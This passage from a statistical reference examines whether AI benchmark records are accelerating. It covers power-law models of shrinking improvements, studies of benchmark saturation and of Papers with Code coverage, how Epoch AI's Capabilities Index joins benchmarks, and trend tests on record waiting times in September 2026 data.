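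The test used the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements. For each benchmark, Erdil and Sevilla left out the last improvement, fitted the model to the earlier ones and forecast the one left out. They also tried a version of the model in which the steps shrink exponentially.

| Forecast | Error with extra weight on large misses (per cent) | Average absolute error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
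| No change | 24.0 | 16.9 |
| Steps shrink exponentially | 17.3 | 10.8 |
| Steps shrink as a power law | 16.9 | 10.6 |

Both versions easily beat the forecast of no change, which could never be right because every missing result was an improvement. The average of a benchmark's past improvements would have been a better comparison. Erdil and Sevilla used that average for speedruns but found it hard to construct from such short AI series. The two shrinking patterns performed so similarly that the data didn't show which one describes AI better. The evidence that improvements shrink at all is much stronger, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for β runs from −0.69 to −0.46, well below zero.

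Individual improvements varied widely around the trend. Erdil and Sevilla estimated that an improvement ten times the typical size happens at most about once in fifty records. On the benchmark with an error rate of 20 per cent and nine earlier improvements, such a jump would reduce the error rate to 12.4 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent for a typical improvement. Their one-in-fifty figure is rounded and based on a jump of about 7.4 times the typical size. The spread in the fitted model gives odds of about one in sixty for a full tenfold jump.

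Rare jumps turn up often when people watch many benchmarks. If one improvement in fifty is such a jump, 1,552 improvements would include about 31. A spectacular result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the whole field has changed pace.

### Why the waits ruled out random search

Erdil and Sevilla also used the waiting times between records to reject a popular explanation of progress. Economists have modelled research as a random search, which is in effect the i.i.d. model of attempts that never improve. Under that model, if attempts come at a constant rate, each wait should be nearly three times as long as the one before. In both speedrunning and AI, the waits stayed roughly constant or at most lengthened slowly.

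Erdil and Sevilla didn't run a statistical test because they considered the mismatch obvious. That seems fair for the longest series, which had 13 improvements and therefore 14 successive best scores. Random search would need about 675,000 attempts to produce that many on average. But a typical benchmark in the data had only three or four improvements, and the waits between so few could look roughly constant by luck.

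The result doesn't rule out random search with a growing rate of attempts. The economist Charles Jones proposed that researchers combine existing ideas, so the number of possible attempts grows exponentially as ideas accumulate. New records then arrive at a constant average rate, as in Yang's model of a growing population. Erdil and Sevilla objected that this explains very little, because a model can fit any record series if both the distribution and the rate of attempts can be chosen freely. But their objection doesn't settle whether AI records arrived steadily because methods improved or because more researchers were trying them.

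### How steps can shrink while progress accelerates

Erdil and Sevilla modeled the size of each improvement by its record number and didn't use dates, so smaller steps don't necessarily mean slower progress. In a series of 12 improvements that follows their fitted power law, the last six add about half as much as the first six. If the last six take as long as the first six, progress is slowing down. But if more than 15 improvements arrived in the same time instead of six, progress would speed up even though each step was smaller.

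Progress can also accelerate across benchmarks even if records don't become more frequent. Researchers replace old benchmarks with harder ones, and the early records on each new benchmark again bring large gains. The invented example below has one record a year and measures gains on a common scale of ability.

| Benchmark | Years in use | Gain each year | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
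| First | 4 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 3.75 |
| Second | 2 | 8, 4 | 6 |
| Third | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The steps on the first two benchmarks shrink, and no benchmark starts with a larger step than the one before. The average gain still more than doubles, because researchers move to the next benchmark sooner and spend more of their time on the large early steps. Determining whether this happened in AI requires a measure that links the separate benchmarks, because their scales differ.

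### Steady growth, plateaus and bursts

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, studied the shape of the SOTA curve, which shows the best score on a benchmark over time. They gathered 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and natural language processing. Only about half had results from three or more dates. For 654 benchmarks, they could draw curves with at least five entries over at least a year, 1,079 curves in all because some benchmarks report several measures. They then used a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar items, to sort the curves into three clusters:

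- Steady growth: 460 curves, or 43 per cent.
- Early gains followed by a plateau: 378 curves, or 35 per cent.
- A long plateau followed by a burst: 241 curves, or 22 per cent.

Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on individual benchmarks was hard to predict and prone to sudden bursts. Chance may explain the number of late bursts, however. A curve with five entries has four gains, and if their order were random, the largest would come last in a quarter of such curves. The clustering method doesn't use exactly this rule, but the comparison shows that 22 per cent of curves could easily have a late burst without any change in the underlying pace.

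A plateau is ambiguous too. Ott and colleagues list three possible causes: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or the score has reached the highest level the benchmark allows. If researchers have lost interest, nobody is trying to set a record, so we can't learn anything about what AI can do from a long wait for one.

Some bursts probably had a common cause. Large gains in natural language processing clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019, and Ott and colleagues suggest that language models improved sharply while the benchmarks still had room for higher scores. Researchers also carried methods between fields, applying convolutional networks to text after they had succeeded with images, and later applying transformers from language processing to images. When one such advance raises scores on ten benchmarks in the same year, those gains are not independent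 signs of acceleration.

The sizes of these gains are difficult to compare across benchmarks, because Ott and colleagues expressed each gain as a share of the total gain on its benchmark so far. Since the shares add up to 100 per cent, the average gain is 50 per cent on a benchmark with two improvements and 10 per cent on one with ten, even if results on the second improved far more.

### Did the benchmarks stay unsaturated?

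Erdil and Sevilla inferred from the value of β that AI benchmarks were far from saturation, the point at which scores can hardly rise any further. In the model, the record approaches a limit only if β is below −1, because the steps then shrink so quickly that even an endless series of them adds up to a finite amount. The AI estimate was −0.57, clearly above that threshold.

Speedrunning shows why this inference is weak. Every game takes some minimum time to finish, so a limit exists, but the average β was −0.93, with a confidence interval that included −1. A series can follow a power law for a long time before a limit affects it. The AI series were much shorter than the speedrunning ones. Thirteen steps of typical size would reduce an error rate of 50 per cent only to about 24 per cent, which is too far from zero to show what happens near a limit. Erdil and Sevilla expected most benchmarks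 to have a minimum error rate above zero, and they thought the pattern would probably change as scores approached it.

Ott and colleagues used the same website and found that many benchmarks quickly approached saturation. Both results can be right, because a saturated benchmark stops producing records and so contributes few improvements to the power-law model. Benchmarks with fewer than three improvements contributed none. The model therefore mainly describes benchmarks that still had room to improve.

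The forecast of further progress was correct. No general slowdown stopped AI models from improving, and by 2026 they had largely solved many benchmarks much harder than those in the 2021 data. Although the earlier benchmarks had been described as "far from saturation," they did not remain useful for many years.

### The communities behind the records

Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied who was setting the records. They linked about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to the papers that reported them, then grouped the researchers and institutions into communities. The communities most likely to improve the state of the art involved several institutions, combined universities with companies, and kept working on the same benchmark for a long time. The presence of a technology giant such as Google or Microsoft also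 made success more likely, according to the European Commission's AI Watch in *AI research* (2021).

This doesn't show that collaboration causes records. Large companies have more computing power, and successful groups may attract partners because they are already ahead. The finding does matter for tests on the waiting times, because if the same community sets several records in a row, their dates depend on its funding and publication schedule, and the waits are no more independent than those in the women's pole vault.

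### A constant rate across thousands of benchmarks

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to measure the pace of the whole field. They combined 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets from Papers with Code into the Aggregate State of the Art Index. For each day, they calculated:

growth of the index = average relative improvement × (pairs improved that day / pairs added in the past year)

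The average gives more weight to pairs with more results. Multiplying the daily growth factors together produces an index that can keep rising after scores on old benchmarks can no longer improve, because researchers keep adding new benchmarks.

The index grew exponentially at a roughly constant rate, doubling about every two and a half to three years, so it showed no value acceleration on a logarithmic scale. Published papers and patents on AI doubled only about every ten years. Douglas and Verstyuk explain this slower rate with an economic model in which doubling computing power, with the same number of researchers, raises research output by about 15 per cent. If computing power doubles every two years, this alone doubles output every ten years.

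The constant rate is only an approximation. Douglas and Verstyuk note that the index grew faster in recent years, and they suspect that AI research was taking a growing share of the world's computing power. They point out that revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. They compared the index with their model using only 14 yearly values, too few to locate a change of pace with much confidence.

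The formula can also make AI appear to advance faster when the number of new benchmarks drops. Suppose one pair improves by 5 per cent on a given day. If researchers added 100 pairs in the past year, the index grows by 0.05 per cent, but if they added only 50, it grows by 0.1 per cent. Ott and colleagues found such a drop in new benchmarks in natural language processing in 2020. Conversely, if new benchmarks and new records both become twice as common, the index keeps growing at the same rate and does not show the arrival acceleration.

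The size of an improvement depends on how a benchmark reports its results. A rise in accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent counts as an improvement of 5.6 per cent, but the same result reported as a fall in error rate from 10 to 5 per cent counts as an improvement of 50 per cent. The doubling time of the index therefore depends partly on which measure each benchmark reports.

### Records per attempt in nine fields

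Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, also studied the waits between records, but counted them in attempts. They compared nine fields, including superconductors, data science competitions and Formula 1. Their AI data covered 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms from Papers with Code, an average of 27 attempts per task.

Under random search, the number of records would grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts. In all nine fields it grew faster than that, but more slowly than the number of attempts itself, so records became rarer per attempt. To explain this, Yin and Wang propose a model that mixes radical innovations, which start afresh, with incremental ones, which improve one component of the current best solution at a time. Each incremental success moves the search to a new component, where further improvements are easier to find, so records tend to come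 in bursts. In the model, the number of records in a long series grows roughly in proportion to n / ln n, where n is the number of attempts. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, it would increase by a factor of about 6.7, compared with 1.4 under random search and 10 if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record.

This is compatible with the roughly constant waits Erdil and Sevilla saw, provided researchers made more attempts each year. Because Yin and Wang counted attempts instead of days, their study doesn't show whether AI records accelerated over time.

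Yin and Wang also found heavy-tailed waits, with most attempts falling in a few long periods without a record. Random search produces heavy-tailed waits too, so they alone don't indicate unusual burstiness. Yin and Wang found stronger evidence in a correlation between the time since the last record and the time until the next one, which random search does not produce. One record seemed to make another more likely soon afterwards. But differences between tasks can create the same correlation. If easy tasks have short waits and hard tasks have long ones, short waits will tend to follow short waits in the pooled data, even when the records on each task fall at random.

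### The end of Papers with Code

Most of these findings depend on Papers with Code, which was never complete. Ott and colleagues checked its coverage using 20 benchmark datasets and the 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. In a random sample of 365 citing papers, 14 reported a new best result, which implies about 291 such papers in total. Papers with Code included only 95, or about a third. Because this estimate is based on just 14 papers, the true share could be between about 20 and 60 per cent.

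Missing records distort every measure of a series. Two small steps merge into one large jump, and the waits get longer. If two-thirds of the records were missing at random, the coefficient of variation would rise from 0 to 0.82 for perfectly regular waits and fall from 2 to 1.41 for a very bursty series, making both look more like a Poisson process. Ott and colleagues also cite an analysis that found some bias in the site towards recent work. More complete coverage of later years would make records seem to arrive more often, which is the pattern a test for arrival acceleration is meant to detect.

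Papers with Code started in 2018, joined Facebook AI in 2019 and disappeared in mid-2025. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) report in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* that part of the historical benchmark tables and leaderboards cannot be recovered, because many entries came from third parties rather than the papers' authors. Coursera notes that the site's data remain publicly available, so researchers can still study older records from saved copies.

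Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offered to continue the project. López-Moreno and colleagues point out that its platform accepts results only for models that are publicly available there, which excludes many record-holders. In May 2026 a Hugging Face engineer launched a revival of the original site. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reports that the revived site had about 3,000 results a week later.

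Other researchers are building specialised replacements. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes one that collects results from papers on data in the form of networks. Its developers found that papers regularly compare a new method with a weak version of an old one. Among papers that report results on a dataset called Cornell, 57 per cent included no advanced method that beat the best known result from a simple neural network. The best score in a paper is therefore often not a record. The developers also warn that their leaderboard may combine results that researchers measured in different ways.

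Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found that AI developers now establish the state of the art largely in press releases and company blog posts instead of peer-reviewed papers. The companies choose which benchmarks to highlight and can publish a score on the day they release a model. A series that combines old papers with recent announcements could show shorter waits between records simply because results become public sooner and more often.

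## Can a benchmark score be treated like a race time?

A race time measures a runner's speed directly, in a unit that stays the same from year to year. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right, but most people care more about the ability behind it. An essay on measuring AI, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, illustrates the difference. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, but someone who gets six maths questions right out of ten isn't 50 per cent better at maths than someone who gets four. The higher score is still evidence of greater ability, so scores give a rough ranking even where the size of the gap means little.

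### Equal steps below a ceiling

A benchmark score is limited by the test, whereas a sprinter's time is limited by the human body. No model can score above 100 per cent, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below that. Scores often have a floor too, because guessing on questions with four options earns about 25 per cent.

Near a ceiling, the size of a step depends heavily on how one measures it. Suppose that one record raises the best score from 50 to 67 per cent and a later one raises it from 90 to 95:

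| Measure of the step | From 50 to 67 per cent | From 90 to 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 17 | 5 |
| Share of remaining failures removed (per cent) | 34 | 50 |
| Factor by which the odds of success rise | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The odds are the number of successes per failure. They roughly double in both steps, from 1 to about 2 in the first and from 9 to 19 in the second, so the steps are almost equal on the log-odds scale that Erdil and Sevilla used. If both steps took the same time, progress slowed when measured in points, sped up when measured by the share of failures removed, and stayed nearly steady in log-odds.

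The ceiling also affects the dates of records, and changing the scale cannot fix that. If the best model has answered 190 of 200 questions correctly, at most ten more records are possible. Once a model answers all 200, a better one can only tie it, so the absence of new records after that would not show that AI progress had slowed.

### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Sprinters have raced over 100 metres for more than a century, but benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 widely used text benchmarks. They define a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is close to the highest that models can achieve. To measure this, they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided it by the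 standard error of that gap to get R, and calculated:

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart. It was at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those 29.

These counts depend on a strong assumption. To keep test size from dominating the result, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as one with about 32. If the best model scores 95 per cent on such a test and the fifth-best scores 93, the index is 0.89. If the standard error used all 1,000 questions, the index would be 0.03, which they class as low.

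The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark would count as highly saturated if five models all scored about 30 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call such a benchmark stagnant, since a new kind of model might spread the scores out again. Their result is therefore better evidence that top models are hard to tell apart on nearly half of these benchmarks than evidence that models have solved them.

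About 43 per cent of benchmarks released in the previous two years were highly saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference to saturation either, although only eight benchmarks had secret questions. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

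A benchmark that stops being useful after two years produces only a short series of records, and statistical tests on short series have little power. A longer series has to combine benchmarks.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks

Epoch AI combines them with item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each AI model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the relationship between them:

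expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. WeirdML, the coding benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty of about 145.4 but very different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
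| Expected score at ECI 140 (per cent) | 39 | 25 |
| Expected score at ECI 145 (per cent) | 49 | 48 |
| Expected score at ECI 150 (per cent) | 59 | 72 |
| ECI points needed to go from 20 to 80 per cent | about 35 | about 13 |

A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but only over a narrow range of ability. Models outside that range all score close to 0 or 100 per cent.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose models A and B take an easy test, and B and C take a hard one. B's two results show how much harder the second test is, and so roughly where C stands relative to A. The fitting procedure does this for all models and benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible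 model-benchmark pairs.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets two reference models by convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius set two fixed points for temperature. Ho and colleagues instead tied their scale to a benchmark called WinoGrande, and on that scale GPT-5 scores 2.65. Because their values are fixed, the two reference models have no margin of error on the ECI, and every other model's margin describes uncertainty about its position relative to them.

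Epoch AI originally looked for the single set of values that best fit the observed scores. In November 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Emilia Álvarez reported a switch to a Bayesian model, which produces many plausible sets of values. Each published score is the average across those sets.

### Does the scale need a natural unit?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the ECI formula, a ten-point rise multiplies a model's expected odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and 2.2 on WeirdML, whatever its starting score.

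*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these equal intervals come from the choice of S-curve, not the data. The cumulative normal curve, another common choice, has a similar shape but gives different intervals. A rise from 98 to 99 per cent is as large as one from 50 to 67 on the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses, but only about 60 per cent as large on the normal curve.

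According to the essay, this would hardly change the broad picture, because the ECI already correlates at about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order. The essay's more serious concern is another assumption: that every benchmark follows the same curve once shifted and stretched. If that is wrong, a change in how people design benchmarks could look like a change in the pace of AI. Without the assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

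Even equal intervals on the ECI would not be equal on other measures. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Steady progress on the ECI would therefore look like acceleration in the time horizon when measured in minutes.

The objection applies to tests of value acceleration but not to tests of arrival acceleration or burstiness, because record dates depend only on the order of the scores, so the scores do not need a natural unit.

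As the essay notes, record dates depend on how labs divide their progress into releases. They can also depend on which benchmarks the index includes, because a single number can't fully describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If a Claude and a Gemini model are within a point of each other, a few extra coding benchmarks could decide which one holds the record. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single capability with four and predicts left-out scores much better than a one-number version. With four capabilities, a model could hold the record for long autonomous tasks without holding the one for abstract puzzles.

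### Records within the margin of error

A stopwatch is accurate enough to settle most races, but an ECI score is an estimate, sometimes based on as few as four benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, 17 records follow GPT-4's, and 14 of them beat the previous record by less than 3 points. The 90 per cent interval around a record-holder's score typically extends about 2.6 points in each direction, so most of these gains are about the size of the uncertainty or smaller.

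The published intervals allow a rough estimate of the probability that a new record-holder was really more capable than the old one. The table assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent and normally distributed.

| New record-holder and previous one | Lead (ECI points) | Rough probability that the new one is better (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4 | 0.32 | 54 |
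| GPT-5 Pro over GPT-5 | 0.29 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5 over GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.77 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro over GPT-5.4 Pro | 3.16 | 91 |
| o1 over o1-mini | 6.03 | more than 99.9 |

The true probabilities may be further from 50 per cent, because models tested on the same benchmarks share some errors, which cancel out in a comparison. With the new Bayesian method, an analyst can estimate these probabilities by calculating the share of plausible sets of values in which one model is ahead of the other.

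The first row affects the waiting times most. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's 352-day lead by a third of a point, a margin that gives little better than even odds that it was really ahead. If Claude 3 Opus had scored slightly lower, GPT-4 would have led for 392 days, until GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024.

Noise can create records even when nothing improves. If labs released ten equally capable models in succession, the i.i.d. model would predict 2.9 records on average. The first score counts as one, so about two later models would appear to be improvements. Noise can also hide real improvement, because a better model may fail to beat an earlier model's lucky score.

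The intervals don't account for every kind of error. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that Epoch AI uses a model's best score on each benchmark. A model tested at several levels of thinking effort therefore has more chances of a lucky result. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks or report only flattering scores. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

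### How revisions change the list

Officials sometimes annul a race record, but they don't re-estimate the times of past races. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it refits the ECI, and it also corrects the underlying data. Its tables from December 2025 and September 2026 disagree about several records:

| Model | December 2025 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.32 on 24 May 2024: a record | 127.17 on 14 May and 132.69 on 24 September 2024: neither a record |
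| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 on 20 June 2024: not a record | 130.00 on 20 June 2024: a record |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03, behind Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 | 153.31, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 153.06 |

The December table had one entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Google had released two versions. The entry was dated May, but its score was close to that of the September 2024 version, so it probably combined the earlier version's release date with the later version's results. This gave Google a record it had not earned and kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet off the list. After Epoch AI separated the versions, neither set a record. The first was released a day after GPT-4o and scored lower than it, and the second was released twelve days after o1-mini, which had scored higher.

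This one correction changed GPT-4o's lead from 11 days to 38, and the next lead from 111 days to 84. It also removed a four-point jump in May 2024, just after the date where Epoch AI's December analysis had placed a change in the pace of progress.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, moved because its score rose by 1.28 points between the two versions while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 0.93, which reversed their order. In the September data, the record for GPT-5.2's release day belongs to GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger model that OpenAI released alongside it and that was missing from the December table. Gemini 3 Pro's lead therefore ended after 23 days in the September data, whereas in the December table it still led in mid-December.

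Release dates have also changed. The lead held by o1 lasted 113 days in the December table, 104 in the September table and 98 in Epoch AI's own study of leads, depending on the release date used for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The December version has 13 records from GPT-4 to the end of 2025 and the September version has 14, with 12 models on both lists. In December, Epoch AI tested the stability of its rankings by adding older models and sparser data. The largest change was Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 97th to 102nd place, and the third-largest was a move of one place. Changes this small should have little effect on a long-term trend, but even a move of one place can add or remove a record.

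### Margins and repeated tests

One remedy is to count a record only if it beats the old one by a set margin. Gouet and colleagues studied a strict version, δ-records, in which a result must beat the best so far by at least δ. With a margin of 3 points, only o1-mini, o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro would qualify after GPT-4. That leaves three waiting times, too few for a useful test.

A more practical rule compares each model with the last record that counted, so that small gains can add up. Applied to the September data, with GPT-4 as the first record, it gives:

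| Required margin (ECI points) | Number of records |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 |

A margin of 1 point removes the four narrowest leads, including those of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5. Larger margins remove more noise but also more of the data.

Any margin also creates close calls. With a margin of 3 points, GPT-5 misses a record by 0.06 points and GPT-5 Pro sets one instead. With a margin of 2.9, GPT-5 sets the record, which changes which later models qualify. The total is still nine records, but three belong to different models. An analyst should therefore try several margins and distrust any result that depends on one of them.

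A fixed margin also makes the record dates depend on the scale, because it treats 3 points as the same improvement at 130 as at 160. An analyst could avoid this by requiring a minimum probability instead, for example by counting a model as a record only if it beats all earlier ones in at least 90 per cent of the plausible sets of values from the Bayesian model.

The other remedy keeps every record but repeats the whole test many times, for example on bootstrap samples, which are versions of the index refitted to randomly resampled data. In each sample, the analyst finds the best score so far at every date, lists the records and calculates the test statistic. If most samples give a similar result, that result doesn't depend on a few lucky scores. Epoch AI refitted its trend lines this way in 500 bootstrap samples, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* identifies the record-holders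 separately in each plausible set of values.

The analyst should use complete samples. Varying each model's score independently within its published interval would stop the models' shared errors from canceling out, and the lead would switch too often between closely matched models. Complete samples are still noisy, because each one adds random variation to scores that already contain some.

Resampling can't correct a mistake in the data either. If the December table had the wrong date for Gemini 1.5 Pro, all 500 samples built from it would have had the same wrong date. The only way to find out how much such mistakes matter is to repeat the analysis on another version of the index.

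## What do the tests show on a current AI index?

Tests on Epoch AI's September 2026 data show that records on the ECI came more often after February 2024 than in the year before, but they show no clear sign that the pace has risen since. Epoch AI published the scores and release dates, but the calculations in this section were done for this reference.

Epoch AI lists record-holders separately for reasoning models and other models. Merging the lists and keeping only the models that beat every earlier model of either kind leaves 18. When several record-breaking models came out on the same day, only the highest-scoring one counts. The data end on 13 August 2026, the date of the latest release.

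| Record-holder | Release date | ECI score | Days until the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.51 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 9 April 2024 | 127.61 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | 84 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | 96 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | 104 |
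| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | 16 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | 55 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 49 |
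| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 65 so far |

The 17 completed waits total 1,183 days, with a mean of 70 days and a median of 49. The mean is much higher than the median because of GPT-4's long lead.

### Improvement is certain

From GPT-4 onwards, the data contain 226 models. If their scores were i.i.d., they would produce 6.0 records on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1, and the chance of at least the 18 records observed would be less than one in 10,000. A growing number of releases can't explain the excess, because the i.i.d. model already counts every release as an attempt. Growing variance alone can't explain it either, because every model in the data from July and August 2026 scored at least 145, well above the best score of 2023, GPT-4's 126.

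Since steady improvement could also produce 18 records, testing for acceleration requires the waits and the scores.

### Results with and without GPT-4's lead

The table gives each measure for the whole series and for a shorter one that starts with Claude 3 Opus. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which check only for a speed-up.

| Measure | All 17 waits | Without the first wait |
|---|---|---|
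| Mean wait (days) | 70 | 52 |
| Coefficient of variation, r | 1.07 | 0.46 |
| Burstiness, B | 0.03 | −0.37 |
| Corrected burstiness, A | 0.08 | −0.40 |
| Memory coefficient, M | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Arrival acceleration (area) | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Value acceleration (area) | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Laplace statistic | 1.89 (p = 0.029) | 0.26 (p = 0.40) |
| Lewis–Robinson statistic | 1.77 (p = 0.038) | 0.56 (p = 0.29) |

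With all 17 waits, both trend tests detect acceleration in record arrivals at the 0.05 level but not at the 0.01 level. Removing one wait takes away nearly all of the evidence.

The shuffling test that Kvaløy and Lindqvist recommend for small samples gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the whole series. Most of the evidence comes from the longest wait being first, which would happen one time in 17 in a random order. With that wait kept first, about a fifth of all possible orders of the other 16 waits would give a result at least as strong as the real one, so those 16 waits add little evidence of acceleration.

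Value acceleration follows the same pattern. One test of the area of 0.13 is to shuffle the waits, keeping each paired with the gain that ended it. The resulting areas vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, so 0.13 could easily arise by chance. In the shorter series, the area falls slightly below zero, partly because o1-mini and o1, which made unusually large gains, come near the start.

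The whole series shows no burstiness, since its A of 0.08 is close to that of a typical Poisson process. But this value combines one extremely long wait with 16 waits that are unusually similar in length, so it doesn't describe either part.

### Was GPT-4's lead an exception or a slower era?

One reading is that a single exceptional model produced the apparent acceleration. The other is that GPT-4's lead is evidence of acceleration, because it shows how slowly records fell in 2023. On the second reading, removing the longest wait from the start of the series hides the acceleration by discarding the slow period.

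The length of the lead gives the second reading some support. If 17 waits totalling 1,183 days came from a Poisson process, the chance that at least one would last 352 days or more is about 6 per cent, and the chance that the first would is about 0.35 per cent. The 0.35 per cent figure exaggerates the evidence, because the first wait was singled out only after it was seen to be long.

An overestimated score is also unlikely to explain GPT-4's lead. The June 2023 version scored 121.92, about four points less than the original from March. Even if the original had scored only 121.92, no other model would have taken the record until the first version of GPT-4 Turbo. Epoch AI dates that model to 25 January 2024, although its name refers to November 2023. With either date, GPT-4 would have led for about eight months or more.

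But AI developers can make progress during a long wait for a record. In May 2023, the best model in the data from a developer other than OpenAI was Google's PaLM 2-L, at 114.72. Anthropic's Claude 2 reached 119.51 in July and Claude Instant reached 121.07 in August, before Claude 3 Opus took the record in February 2024. The best score among OpenAI's rivals had risen almost 12 points in just over nine months. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, and PaLM 2-L's score is very uncertain, but this looks more like a year spent closing the gap to one model than a slow year for the whole field.

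The choice of starting point matters for the same reason. Epoch AI starts its trend at GPT-4 because it considers GPT-4 the first true frontier model in the standard ECI data. A series that starts with a model far ahead of its competitors is likely to have a long wait before the next record, whether or not records later speed up.

Records from before GPT-4 could settle whether its long lead was an exception or the end of a slower era. If the previous record had stood for 350 days when GPT-4 arrived, adding that wait to the series would raise the Laplace statistic from 1.89 to 2.73 (p = 0.003). If it had stood for only 50 days, the statistic would fall to 1.66 (p = 0.048). The standard ECI has no scores from before 2023. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that earlier models led for similarly long periods, but bases this on provisional and highly uncertain scores. If Epoch AI is right, GPT-4's lead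 was an exception.

The pumpkin and building records also had one very long early wait, but their two eras were clearly different. The case for two eras in AI is weaker because the first era contains only one wait.

### How much do small changes to the list matter?

The p-value of 0.029 also depends on which models count as setting records, and some of the margins are small. The GPT-4 Turbo version from January 2024 scored 125.98, 0.21 points below GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.32. In the data behind Epoch AI's study of leads, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, just below GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29. Each row below shows the effect of a single change to the series.

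| Change to the series | Laplace statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.89 | 0.029 |
| Claude 3 Opus just misses the record | 2.14 | 0.016 |
| The first GPT-4 Turbo just beats GPT-4 | 1.64 | 0.051 |
| Claude Fable 5 just misses the record | 1.56 | 0.059 |
| The period ends on 31 August instead of 13 August | 1.76 | 0.039 |
| Same-day records count separately | 2.50 | 0.006 |

A change of less than half a point in one model's score, well within the margin of error, can move the result across the 0.05 threshold.

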